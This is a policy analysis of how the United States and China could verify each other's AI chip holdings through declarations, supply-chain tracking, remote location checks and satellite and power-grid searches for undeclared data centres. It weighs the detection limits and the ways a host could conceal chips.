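Exports hardly affect the count of China's chips, since Epoch AI found reports of Huawei marketing only a few thousand chips to foreign customers. Scrapped chips are a bigger problem because they are often recorded only in their owners' private equipment registers. ChinaTalk's total does not subtract chips that have burnt out.

A host with something to hide has a reason to exaggerate its losses. If a country with 2 million chips reported that 5% had failed in a year, the inspecting state would have to accept that 100,000 chips were gone. Inspectors could insist on keeping each chip in the ledger until they have seen its remains, but this would not help with chips that owners threw away before the agreement.

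The inspectors' own count should be the most accurate entry, if they look beyond working data centres. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. It assumes a delay of three months between sale and operation, so the other 4 million would have been in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Nvidia held a further $21 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI excludes from its ownership totals.

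Both governments would need to use the same cut-off date and record every chip that moved during the count. Public counts of Chinese sites are too incomplete to replace this process. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as minimums because they include only verified systems.

### How small a stock the ledger could reveal

ChinaTalk's ranges show how precisely an outsider could estimate China's chip stock from public information. Its three estimates for chips inside the country add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The ranges are 175,000 wide for legal imports, 540,000 for domestic production and about 1.15 million for smuggling. Combining these widths as if they were standard errors gives about 1.3 million. Even if inspectors counted every declared chip perfectly, a hidden stock would have to reach about 70% of the country's estimated total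 before the ledger could reliably reveal it. The calculation is rough because the smuggling range is lopsided, but no reasonable adjustment would make public data precise enough.

Without the uncertainty about smuggling, the smallest detectable stock would fall to about 570,000 chips. Access to company records could lower it further, to about 260,000 if the records cut all three ranges to a fifth of their present width. That is still 26 times the size of a 10,000-chip data centre, which satellites have a good chance of finding. If countries' holdings increased tenfold and the percentage errors stayed the same, the number of chips that could go missing unnoticed would also increase tenfold.

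All these sums assume that errors are independent. An error that affects several entries at once, such as a wrong chip price, does not cancel out, and bookkeeping mistakes can fall outside the stated range. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once in Oracle's total and once in the "other" group, which inflated the world figure by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Rival governments should expect similar mistakes in their first ledgers, which is one more reason to allow corrections without penalty.

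Independent estimates of the whole stock might expose a gross error. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimated China's compute from what Chinese AI services seem to need, and put it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including capacity rented abroad. Zakaria's count of chips gave almost the same total. The demand-side estimate relies on a good deal of acknowledged guesswork, so the match may be partly luck.

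An official Chinese speech, cited by a ChinaTalk reader, put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is about the speed of an H100 in the usual training format. If Chinese officials used that format, their figure equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for China. An official total like this could be a starting point for a declaration, once both sides had agreed on what it included.

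China would face larger absolute errors in checking the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips, the TPUs, have the computing power of almost 4 million H100s, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range spans 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.12 million attributed to China. Google long kept all its TPUs for itself, so outsiders have had to rely on disclosures from its supplier Broadcom.

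Other American companies are more transparent. CoreWeave, a large cloud provider, has published its number of chips and its electrical capacity in filings to investors. Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's working chips at 781,000 H100-equivalents, and a separate calculation from electrical capacity gave 734,000, or 6% less. Such filings would give Chinese officials a useful check, but only on companies that have to publish them.

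### Chips in other countries

Chinese companies may have access to more AI computing power abroad than from any single source at home. ChinaTalk's middle estimate is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate includes data centres in Southeast Asia that serve ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and capacity rented from American and European providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets the upper limit at about 9 million, which is all the capacity available to rent at the end of 2025. Cloud companies know who their customers are, but the four largest American providers all declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their capacity served Chinese firms.

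ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use distant chips for large training runs, because of communication delays. One of its readers disagreed, and an incident in Malaysia supports that reader's view. Fortune (2025), citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Developers who carry their data to the chips have little need for a fast connection to China.

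Since chips abroad count towards another country's holdings, the two governments could list them in a separate annex. Each would declare the capacity that its companies own or rent abroad, and the host countries or cloud providers would confirm it. The annex would also help the governments notice if a company later moved its foreign chips home, where they would count as imports in the ordinary balance. If Malaysia took no part, the inspecting state would have to rely on American cloud companies and export records to confirm the declarations, and Beijing might reasonably distrust both.

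### The first declaration

A first declaration would give inspectors figures to compare with these outside estimates. Each government would have to order companies, universities and public bodies to report their chips, then combine the reports and give the list to the other side. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under an agreement through such declarations, leaving the rest to the search for hidden sites.

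Scher and colleagues propose phasing in their full agreement. They would find existing chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, intelligence work and inspections. They would then gather the chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

The governments could sensibly begin with the largest owners. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a few reports would cover most of the American stock. Smaller owners could start reporting once officials had tested the forms and counting rules. Until then, their chips would be missing from the count for legal reasons, so a gap would be weak evidence of cheating.

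Scher and colleagues propose exempting groups of up to 16 H100s, which would create the same problem permanently. If 5,000 laboratories each kept 16 H100s, 80,000 chips would remain outside the monitored facilities. The parties would still need reports of these chips, or inspectors would have to treat 80,000 missing chips as normal.

Gathering chips makes them easier to count and later removals easier to notice. But owners would have to shut down equipment and pay for new buildings, and chips could be lost on the way, so inspectors would have to record serial numbers before and after each move. An agreement that covers only holdings could leave most chips in the large data centres where they already are and gather only those from small sites.

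Governments and companies could start hiding chips before a treaty is signed. Negotiations could last for years, giving a government that expected to declare its chips, or a company that feared losing them, time to hide some. An early cut-off date would help. If the ledger had to account for every chip made since 2022, inspectors could compare the declaration with sales, shipping and bank records from a time when few people had reason to falsify them in anticipation of a treaty. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with incomplete records of old production.

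Owners' temptation to lie would depend on what happened to the chips they declared. If the agreement required owners to shut down declared chips, they would have a reason to hide them so they could keep using them. If it set each country's future quota in proportion to its first declaration, governments might exaggerate instead, which inspectors could catch by asking to see the extra chips. Owners would have the least reason to lie if the agreement only required chips to be counted.

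The people who traded smuggled chips avoided leaving records long before any agreement was in prospect, so these chips would be the easiest for Beijing to omit. Smuggled chips already cause the largest error in the American estimate. Some Chinese owners might be willing to report them but fear for their suppliers, since American prosecutors could use the serial numbers to trace the companies that diverted the chips. Washington might have to promise not to use the declaration in smuggling cases. Some offenders would then escape punishment, but American officials could replace a guess of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents with a list they could check.

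## Following new chips from factory to data centre

Even a complete declaration soon goes out of date, because factories keep shipping new chips. The parties have to track each new chip until it reaches a declared site, to keep N, the number of new chips that go untracked, close to zero. This is easier than finding old chips because nearly all new ones pass through a few companies. Partly for that reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to relying on finding secret data centres.

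### From silicon wafer to server

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In a factory called a fab, lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on the wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. The fab then cuts the finished wafer into dies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the world's advanced processor dies.

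The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that supply it with data quickly. At a packaging plant, machines mount processor dies and memory stacks on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative with comparable scale or yield. Server makers then build the finished chips into computers for data centres.

| Step | Who does it | What inspectors could count |
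|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML alone for EUV | Machines, by serial number and site |
| Fab | TSMC for almost all advanced dies; SMIC for Huawei's Chinese-made dies | Wafers started, working dies, rejected dies |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Stacks sent to each packaging plant |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips and rejects |
| Server assembly | Many companies, including Supermicro | Chips received, servers shipped, spare parts |
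| Installation | Many owners, though a few American companies hold most of the computing power | Chips in racks and in storage |

Most of the companies in the first four rows are outside both the United States and China. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would give inspectors no right to enter plants in Taiwan or South Korea, so inspections there would need separate arrangements. An arrangement with Taiwan would be especially awkward, because Beijing claims the island and would object to anything that treated the Taiwanese government as a party.

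### Comparing the counts

The counts at different steps should agree, which makes it harder to falsify any one of them. Suppose a fab starts W wafers with room for d dies each, and a fraction y of the dies work. If each chip needs k dies and packaging spoils a fraction s of the chips, the number of finished chips should be

W × d × y × (1 − s) / k

Memory gives a second estimate. If the packaging plant uses H stacks and each chip takes m of them, the number should also be

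H × (1 − s) / m

In a hypothetical month, a fab starts 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each, and 70% of the dies work. That gives 420,000 working dies, enough for 210,000 chips with two dies each. If packaging spoils 5%, then 199,500 chips should leave the plant. With eight memory stacks per chip, the plant should have used 1.68 million stacks, including those in the spoiled chips.

If the fab reported that only 66.5% of its dies worked, it could hide enough dies for 10,500 chips a month. But turning those dies into chips would take another 84,000 memory stacks, so the memory maker's deliveries would no longer match the packaging plant's output. Inspectors could also require the fab to keep its rejected dies and test a random sample of them.

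The figures would never match perfectly. A wafer spends months in production, and plants hold stocks of parts, so inspectors would have to compare batches instead of monthly totals. Fabs also make phone processors and other products, so inspectors couldn't tell from a wafer count alone how many AI chips to expect. To tell the products apart, they would need to see some information that chip designers regard as trade secrets.

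Matching counts are better evidence for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's. An American company designs Nvidia's chips, a Taiwanese one makes the dies and mostly foreign companies supply the memory, so falsifying the counts would require cooperation across several countries. Huawei and SMIC both answer to the Chinese government, which could order them to keep matching false records. A memory supplier's sales records would provide an independent check on Huawei only if the supplier were foreign. American inspectors would probably need to be in the fab and the packaging plant.

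### The chain of custody

After packaging, a chip needs a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where it has been since manufacture. The packaging plant would give each chip a serial number and enter it in a registry. Buyer and seller would each report every transfer, so that a transfer one of them left out would still appear in the other's report. Seals on crates would show whether anyone had opened them on the way. At the data centre, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to show whether any were removed. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections are possible immediately if the host admits the inspectors.

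Resale through other countries is a weak point. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual smuggling method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, then somebody relabels them and sends them to China. The shell company then disappears. Consignments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000.

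Printed serial numbers are little use against relabelling, so inspectors would need to read each chip's identity electronically. A seller should remain responsible for a chip until the next owner confirms its arrival. Koopmanschap and Barten would go further and, by default, refuse any transfer outside the monitored system.

Repairs and scrapping create smaller gaps. A data centre may send away a faulty chip and get a different one back, so owners would have to report every replacement. As in the ledger, a scrapped chip should stay on the registry until an inspector has seen its remains. Owners should also account for spare chips in warehouses, because people would take longer to notice a missing spare than a missing chip that was in use.

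Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to keep working as the threshold quantity falls, because every chip has its own record, but they accept that thefts in transit would matter more. If the system lost one chip in a thousand, 10,000 would go missing for every 10 million shipped. Eighty chips could reach the strictest proposed training ban in a year, and keeping losses below that number would mean losing fewer than one chip in 125,000. Few commercial supply chains are likely to be that reliable. Random thefts would probably scatter the chips among many buyers, which makes the total less alarming, but inspectors would still have to investigate whether a government was collecting them.

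### Could a state build a secret fab?

Tracking would fail if a state could make AI chips in a fab that nobody else knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible for frontier chips today, and probably will be for some years, because the plant would be too large and complex. It would also need specialised machines, and the makers of those machines generally know where they delivered them. If inspectors could not track production at a known fab, the parties could require the fab to stop production.

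China's industry is the best test of this argument. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips added about 700,000 H100-equivalents to the country's stock in roughly two years. But a large share of the dies, perhaps most, came from TSMC through intermediaries, so the total overstates what Chinese fabs can make. SMIC made the rest, so a state can produce AI chips without TSMC, though on a smaller scale than Huawei's total sales. Because SMIC is a well-known manufacturer, its output is not evidence that anyone could build a fab in secret.

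Undeclared production at a known fab seems a more realistic danger. The buildings, electricity supply, machines and trained staff are already there, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. If Chinese fabs made 350,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough to match Huawei's recent sales without using foreign dies, and left 1% unrecorded, the hidden output would be 3,500 a year. At that rate, it would take nearly three years to fill a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but less than three months to supply the 800 that could reach a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

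Equipment suppliers could help inspectors find machines that a host had left off its list. ASML's engineers service machines at customers' plants, so the company has some idea of where the machines are and whether they are working. ASML also sells less advanced lithography machines and expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

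American policy may reduce that source of evidence. The Match Act, a bill now before Congress, would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. Its sponsors have dropped a ban on servicing the restricted machines already there, but foreign companies would need American permission to service them. The restrictions could slow Chinese chip production. They would also give Chinese fabs a stronger reason to use domestic machines, whose sales and service records would be kept only in China.

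Secret fabs are more plausible for less advanced chips, which a smaller and simpler plant could make. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such plants to become feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls. They argue that a secret fab would still be larger, and so easier to find, than the secret data centres that inspectors would already be looking for. Tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips would make a secret fab harder to equip.

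Slower chips also make the data centre harder to hide. If a chip is a quarter as fast as an H100 but uses as much electricity, matching 10,000 H100s takes 40,000 chips and about 40 megawatts instead of 10. A state with a secret fab would then have two large sites to conceal. This matters less if the threshold is only a few hundred H100-equivalents, because even the slower chips could fit in an ordinary building.

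### Checking location from a distance

Once a chip is installed, inspectors might be able to check its location without a visit. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that whatever answered is nearby. If the reply takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the distance to the chip is at most

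d = v × t / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the signal has to reach the chip and come back, so a reply within 1 millisecond puts the chip no more than about 100 km away. Radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 km.

Suppose an owner claims that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur. If a server there queries the chip over fibre and receives a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 km. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because busy networks and indirect cables also cause delays. Inspectors could query the chip from several servers at known locations, draw a circle around each server showing the farthest the chip could be, and see where the circles overlap.

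Estimating a chip's location from its response time works better for export control than for an agreement about declared sites. A 100 km circle may be enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia and not in China, but the circle could contain thousands of buildings. Every millisecond the chip takes to prepare its answer adds 100 km to the circle's radius. To confirm a location to within 1 km over fibre, the whole exchange would have to take no more than 10 millionths of a second. Inspectors would therefore need to visit the building or put a trusted device inside it.

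The chip must also prove its identity, or any nearby computer could answer for it. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign its replies. The landmark server checks the signature with a matching public key. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting the private key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The registry would then record a false location even though the signatures were valid.

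Older chips are a further problem. Transformer reports that location checks worked in a demonstration with H100s, but the technique is not yet part of a service that covers all of Nvidia's products. Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, can cryptographically confirm the identity and configuration of the company's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia says the software can monitor the earlier Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H20, but cannot confirm their identity and configuration in this way. The even older A100 is not on the list of supported chips.

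That leaves out much of China's legal stock, including its H20s. Nvidia's software also doesn't cover Huawei's chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a second processor to existing chips to report their location. Inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody detached it.

Remote checks could show that a registered chip had stopped responding, but they would not detect a chip that was never registered. Military computers with no connection to outside networks could not respond to the checks, even if they were where the host had declared them to be.

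### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported American chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the proposal with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

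Eastland reported that on 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to include the measure in the final defence bill. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, but they have passed one every year for half a century.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the June text from the Republican congressman Huizenga (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. Regular audits at the buyer's site could qualify, as could location checks with landmark servers. A trusted company could instead certify that it had accounted for every chip, but an American company would have to show that it controlled the chips continuously, including during repair and disposal. These details may have changed since the summer, although Eastland's sources describe the later changes as minimal.

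Huizenga's text would also let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. This would be the start of a registry, though only for American chips abroad. The text would not authorise the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely). It would exempt all chips inside the United States.

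The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the government would need about ten more full-time staff to carry out the committee's version of the bill, at a total cost of $12 million by 2031. Ten people could process licences and write reports, but they could hardly make regular visits to data centres around the world, so most of the checking would probably fall to the companies.

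On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the software was monitoring more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of these were B200s, they would amount to only about 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

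The software sends data about each server to Nvidia's cloud service. On supported chips, it also collects measurements of the chip's configuration, which the chip signs with its own certificate. Nvidia's verification service compares these measurements with expected values, daily or on request, and returns a pass or a fail. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to estimate location.

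Nvidia plans to continue visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. It has not disclosed any penalty for neoclouds that refuse to cooperate, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Still, the requirement weakens the industry's earlier claim that tracking might be technically infeasible. Customers who want more chips have a reason to comply, but a company that wants to smuggle them may care less about its next order, particularly if it intends to disappear.

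### Trackers and suspected backdoors

Chinese officials have reasons to distrust American tracking. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors, or hidden ways to access or control a device, in its H20 chip. The regulator did not publish technical evidence of any. The following month, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. The trackers were not chip backdoors, but the report gave Beijing another reason to suspect hidden devices.

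Nvidia denies the accusation. In December 2025, when Fleet Intelligence was still optional, Nvidia said that its AI chips contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. It has also released the source code of the program that runs on customers' servers, and says the program can read data but not change settings. Chinese engineers can examine that code, but they would find it much harder to inspect the chip's circuits or the verification service on Nvidia's own computers.

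Beijing also objects to the export controls that the tracking would enforce. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its response to the Chip Security Act and two related bills. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* (Global Times) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who in November called a separate American rule on access to chips abroad "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Better evidence about backdoors would not answer that complaint. A mutual agreement might, if it used tracking to confirm declarations and not to deny China chips, but Washington would have to convince Beijing that it was keeping the two purposes separate.

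### Can one rival's tool serve both?

In its present form, Fleet Intelligence could not support a mutual agreement. Nvidia's new requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, and the June text of the Chip Security Act exempts domestic chips. Chinese officials would learn nothing about the chips in the United States, the ones they would want to check.

Extending the software to American data centres would not be enough. Either government could run its own landmark servers and measure the delays, but both would still depend on Nvidia to confirm which chip had answered. Washington might press the company to issue false identities, which would let an ordinary computer at a declared site answer for a chip somewhere else. American officials would have the same worry about Huawei's chips in China, so each side would find the software least reliable for chips made by its rival's companies.

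Inspectors from both countries could reduce this problem by recording every chip's public key at the packaging plant. The maker could not then invent new identities without adding chips that the inspectors had never seen. It might still have kept copies of the private keys, so the inspectors would have to count some of the chips in person. Baker and colleagues propose using monitoring devices that both sides have examined. This would reduce reliance on either country's chipmakers, but many of these devices do not yet exist.

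## Searching for undeclared data centres from outside

Chips that are missing from both the ledger and the tracking system still need a building, power and cooling. An inspecting state can look for these with its own satellites and other remote sensors, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means. It can do this without the host's permission and without trusting the host's paperwork.

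### What a data centre looks like from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site that draws 10 megawatts has to release about 10 megawatts of heat while it runs. The cooling equipment usually stands around the building or on its roof, and in satellite images it tends to appear as rectangular units with fans on top.

Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of AI data centres, looks for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators (usually diesel) beside the building, and a substation that connects the site to high-voltage power lines. Factories and warehouses rarely have all three. Substations in the United States are usually open to the sky, but those in China are often inside buildings, with only the cables visible.

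Construction gives searchers more time to find a data centre. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when somebody clears land or puts on a roof, but too coarse to show cooling fans. Commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less show the number of fans on each cooling unit.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good example of what satellite images can add in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces the site from October 2023, when clearing began in three zones. Only two of them later had enough cooling for AI chips. In June 2025, coloured fringes on some of the fans showed that the first building was running. The fringes appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade is in a different place each time. Images from 2026 showed water vapour above the cooling towers and cars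 parked outside a second building. By August of that year, three buildings were running, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The builders of Horinger did not hide it. Work began after an official ceremony, and Epoch AI also used company disclosures and a reported figure for rack occupancy.

### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates

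IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers. The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling also has to remove.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A calculation from the water flow stated in a permit gives about 212 megawatts. If lights and power supplies produce at most a sixth of the heat, the computers draw between 175 and 210 megawatts.

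The next step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × equipment overhead)

The overhead here covers the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around the chips. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.74 to account for it, so 100 megawatts would support about 57,000 chips rated at one kilowatt each. When Epoch AI doesn't know the type of chip, it infers it from the owner and the date the building opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power. At that ratio, the building with seven towers would hold roughly 150,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents.

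Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI found smaller errors where it could check. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and in other cases they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. But this was not an independent test, because Epoch AI had used the reference data to tune the model. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

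Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The type of chip matters as much as the cooling. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI lists as the largest AI data centre by computing power, uses about 0.85. If Horinger's 170 megawatts supplied chips as efficient as those in Memphis, the site would hold about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. At Horinger's own ratio, a secret stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 21 megawatts.

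Errors like these are a problem when checking a declared figure by satellite, but they matter less in a search, where inspectors only have to recognise that a building is a data centre and then find out what is inside.

### How much of the stock outsiders have found

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten used an older figure of 15%. The increase suggests that the earlier gap existed largely because people had not been looking for long. Epoch AI lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of nearly 160 megawatts each.

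Most of the other 54% is probably not hidden. The database concentrates on large sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. Epoch AI warns, however, that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

The coverage figure is weak evidence about secret sites, because the researchers made most of their finds after learning roughly where to look from news reports, company announcements and social media. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land and matched the buildings they found there to an Amazon site in Indiana. They did find some Amazon and Microsoft sites without such leads, while looking for one of Meta's. The builders of a covert military project would not announce its location and could avoid a recognisable company style.

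Searching for undeclared data centres is easier in the United States than in China. American local governments often publish air-quality permits that state the number and capacity of a site's generators, and Chinese officials can read them. American officials would probably find fewer such documents about Chinese sites and would have to rely more on images.

Images are sometimes out of date. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used them to confirm the locations of American sites belonging to the largest cloud companies, whose standard designs make the buildings recognisable. It notes that some new facilities may not yet appear in the available images. A government could reduce this problem by ordering new satellite images, but it would have to decide which areas to cover.

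Some large data centres also lack the usual signs. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, although it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. For now, a search that relied on spotting rows of fans could miss a site with well over 10,000 chips, even if nobody had tried to hide it.

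### Clymer's classifier

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a program that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in the sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5 (a university cluster), 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are too few to prove that satellites cannot find small sites. A classifier that recognises half of small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program could start to fail at any size in that range.

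The perfect score above 10 megawatts is stronger evidence if the sample included many large sites. If a program finds ten out of ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 out of 100, the upper limit falls to about 3%. The detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms, so a program that labelled every building a data centre would get a perfect score too.

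No one had tried to hide any of the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this single analysis. The analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but a better search might find smaller ones, and intelligence services may already be able to.

### Why small sites are harder to find

The physical reasons for a limit near 10 megawatts are more convincing than the test. Koopmanschap and Barten explain how cooling equipment changes as a site gets smaller. The table assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent and that nobody is hiding the site.

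| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What looks similar | Prospects for a satellite search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many large outdoor units | Other very large data centres, some heavy industry | Good |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much bigger commercial buildings | Fairly good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Poor |
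| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Very many commercial buildings | Almost none |

A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents attracts attention by its size alone. Horinger has slightly less computing power, and outsiders could follow its construction for nearly three years. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, massive chillers needed to protect billions of dollars' worth of equipment are hard to hide.

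A site with 10,000 AI chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or chillers that make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect a row of towers beside such a small building to stand out.

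Manufacturers' standard designs for a one-megawatt data centre use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad, and many hospitals and offices have them too. Closer pictures from aircraft would help a little, but they show only the outside of the building, and a host can refuse access to its airspace.

A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. The cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings, so even a perfect satellite photograph would give an inspector little reason to search one container rather than another. An agreement that set its threshold at 80 chips, as the strictest training ban implies, therefore could not rely on satellites.

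All these limits are in effect limits on power, and chips are becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in computing power per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents now could hold about 100,000 in five years. The amount of computing power that satellites could miss would therefore keep growing unless their operators learned to find smaller buildings.

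### Electricity records

Electricity meters offer a separate way to look for data centres. An office uses more power by day than by night, while a data centre uses a large and nearly constant amount. An electricity company could look for customers with that pattern and compare their addresses with the declaration.

Many electricity customers besides AI data centres draw power steadily day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which Pilz and Heim warned was probably too low because it missed company-owned and Chinese sites. US officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, the largest drawing up to 500 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock. Below 1 megawatt, the pattern is common because supermarkets and cold stores share it.

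National electricity statistics are too coarse to help. A 10-megawatt site uses about 88 gigawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.002% of American electricity consumption. Inspectors would need records for individual customers, and in a rival country those would come from companies that answer to the host government. That government could leave a customer out of the records or build the site its own power supply. The records are therefore most useful for checking honest declarations and for clearing buildings that looked suspicious in overhead images.

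Maps of the grid are easier to get. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) trained a program to separate areas with at least 20 megawatts of data-centre demand from those with 5 or less. The program used only the surrounding power lines, substations, power plants and generating capacity. It helped sort 194 areas, leaving three uncertain, but all 194 contained data centres that researchers already knew about. Each area also covers well over a thousand square kilometres, so a map like this could show inspectors where a large secret site could get its power, but not which building to inspect.

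### If the host hides the site

Deliberate concealment makes every limit in the table worse. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. Clymer's perfect score above 10 megawatts therefore can't be taken as the detection rate for a government determined to hide its data centres.

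Some researchers describe concealment as under-investigated, and no public study has measured how often searchers find data centres that a government is trying to hide. Intelligence services may know more, but they have good reasons to keep their successes secret, and they cannot count the sites they have missed.

A host can disguise a data centre as an ordinary building or put it underground, but the site must still release its heat, and releasing 100 megawatts unnoticed is much harder than releasing one. The site also needs workers and deliveries for as long as it operates, and throughout that time the host has to avoid mistakes that would reveal it.

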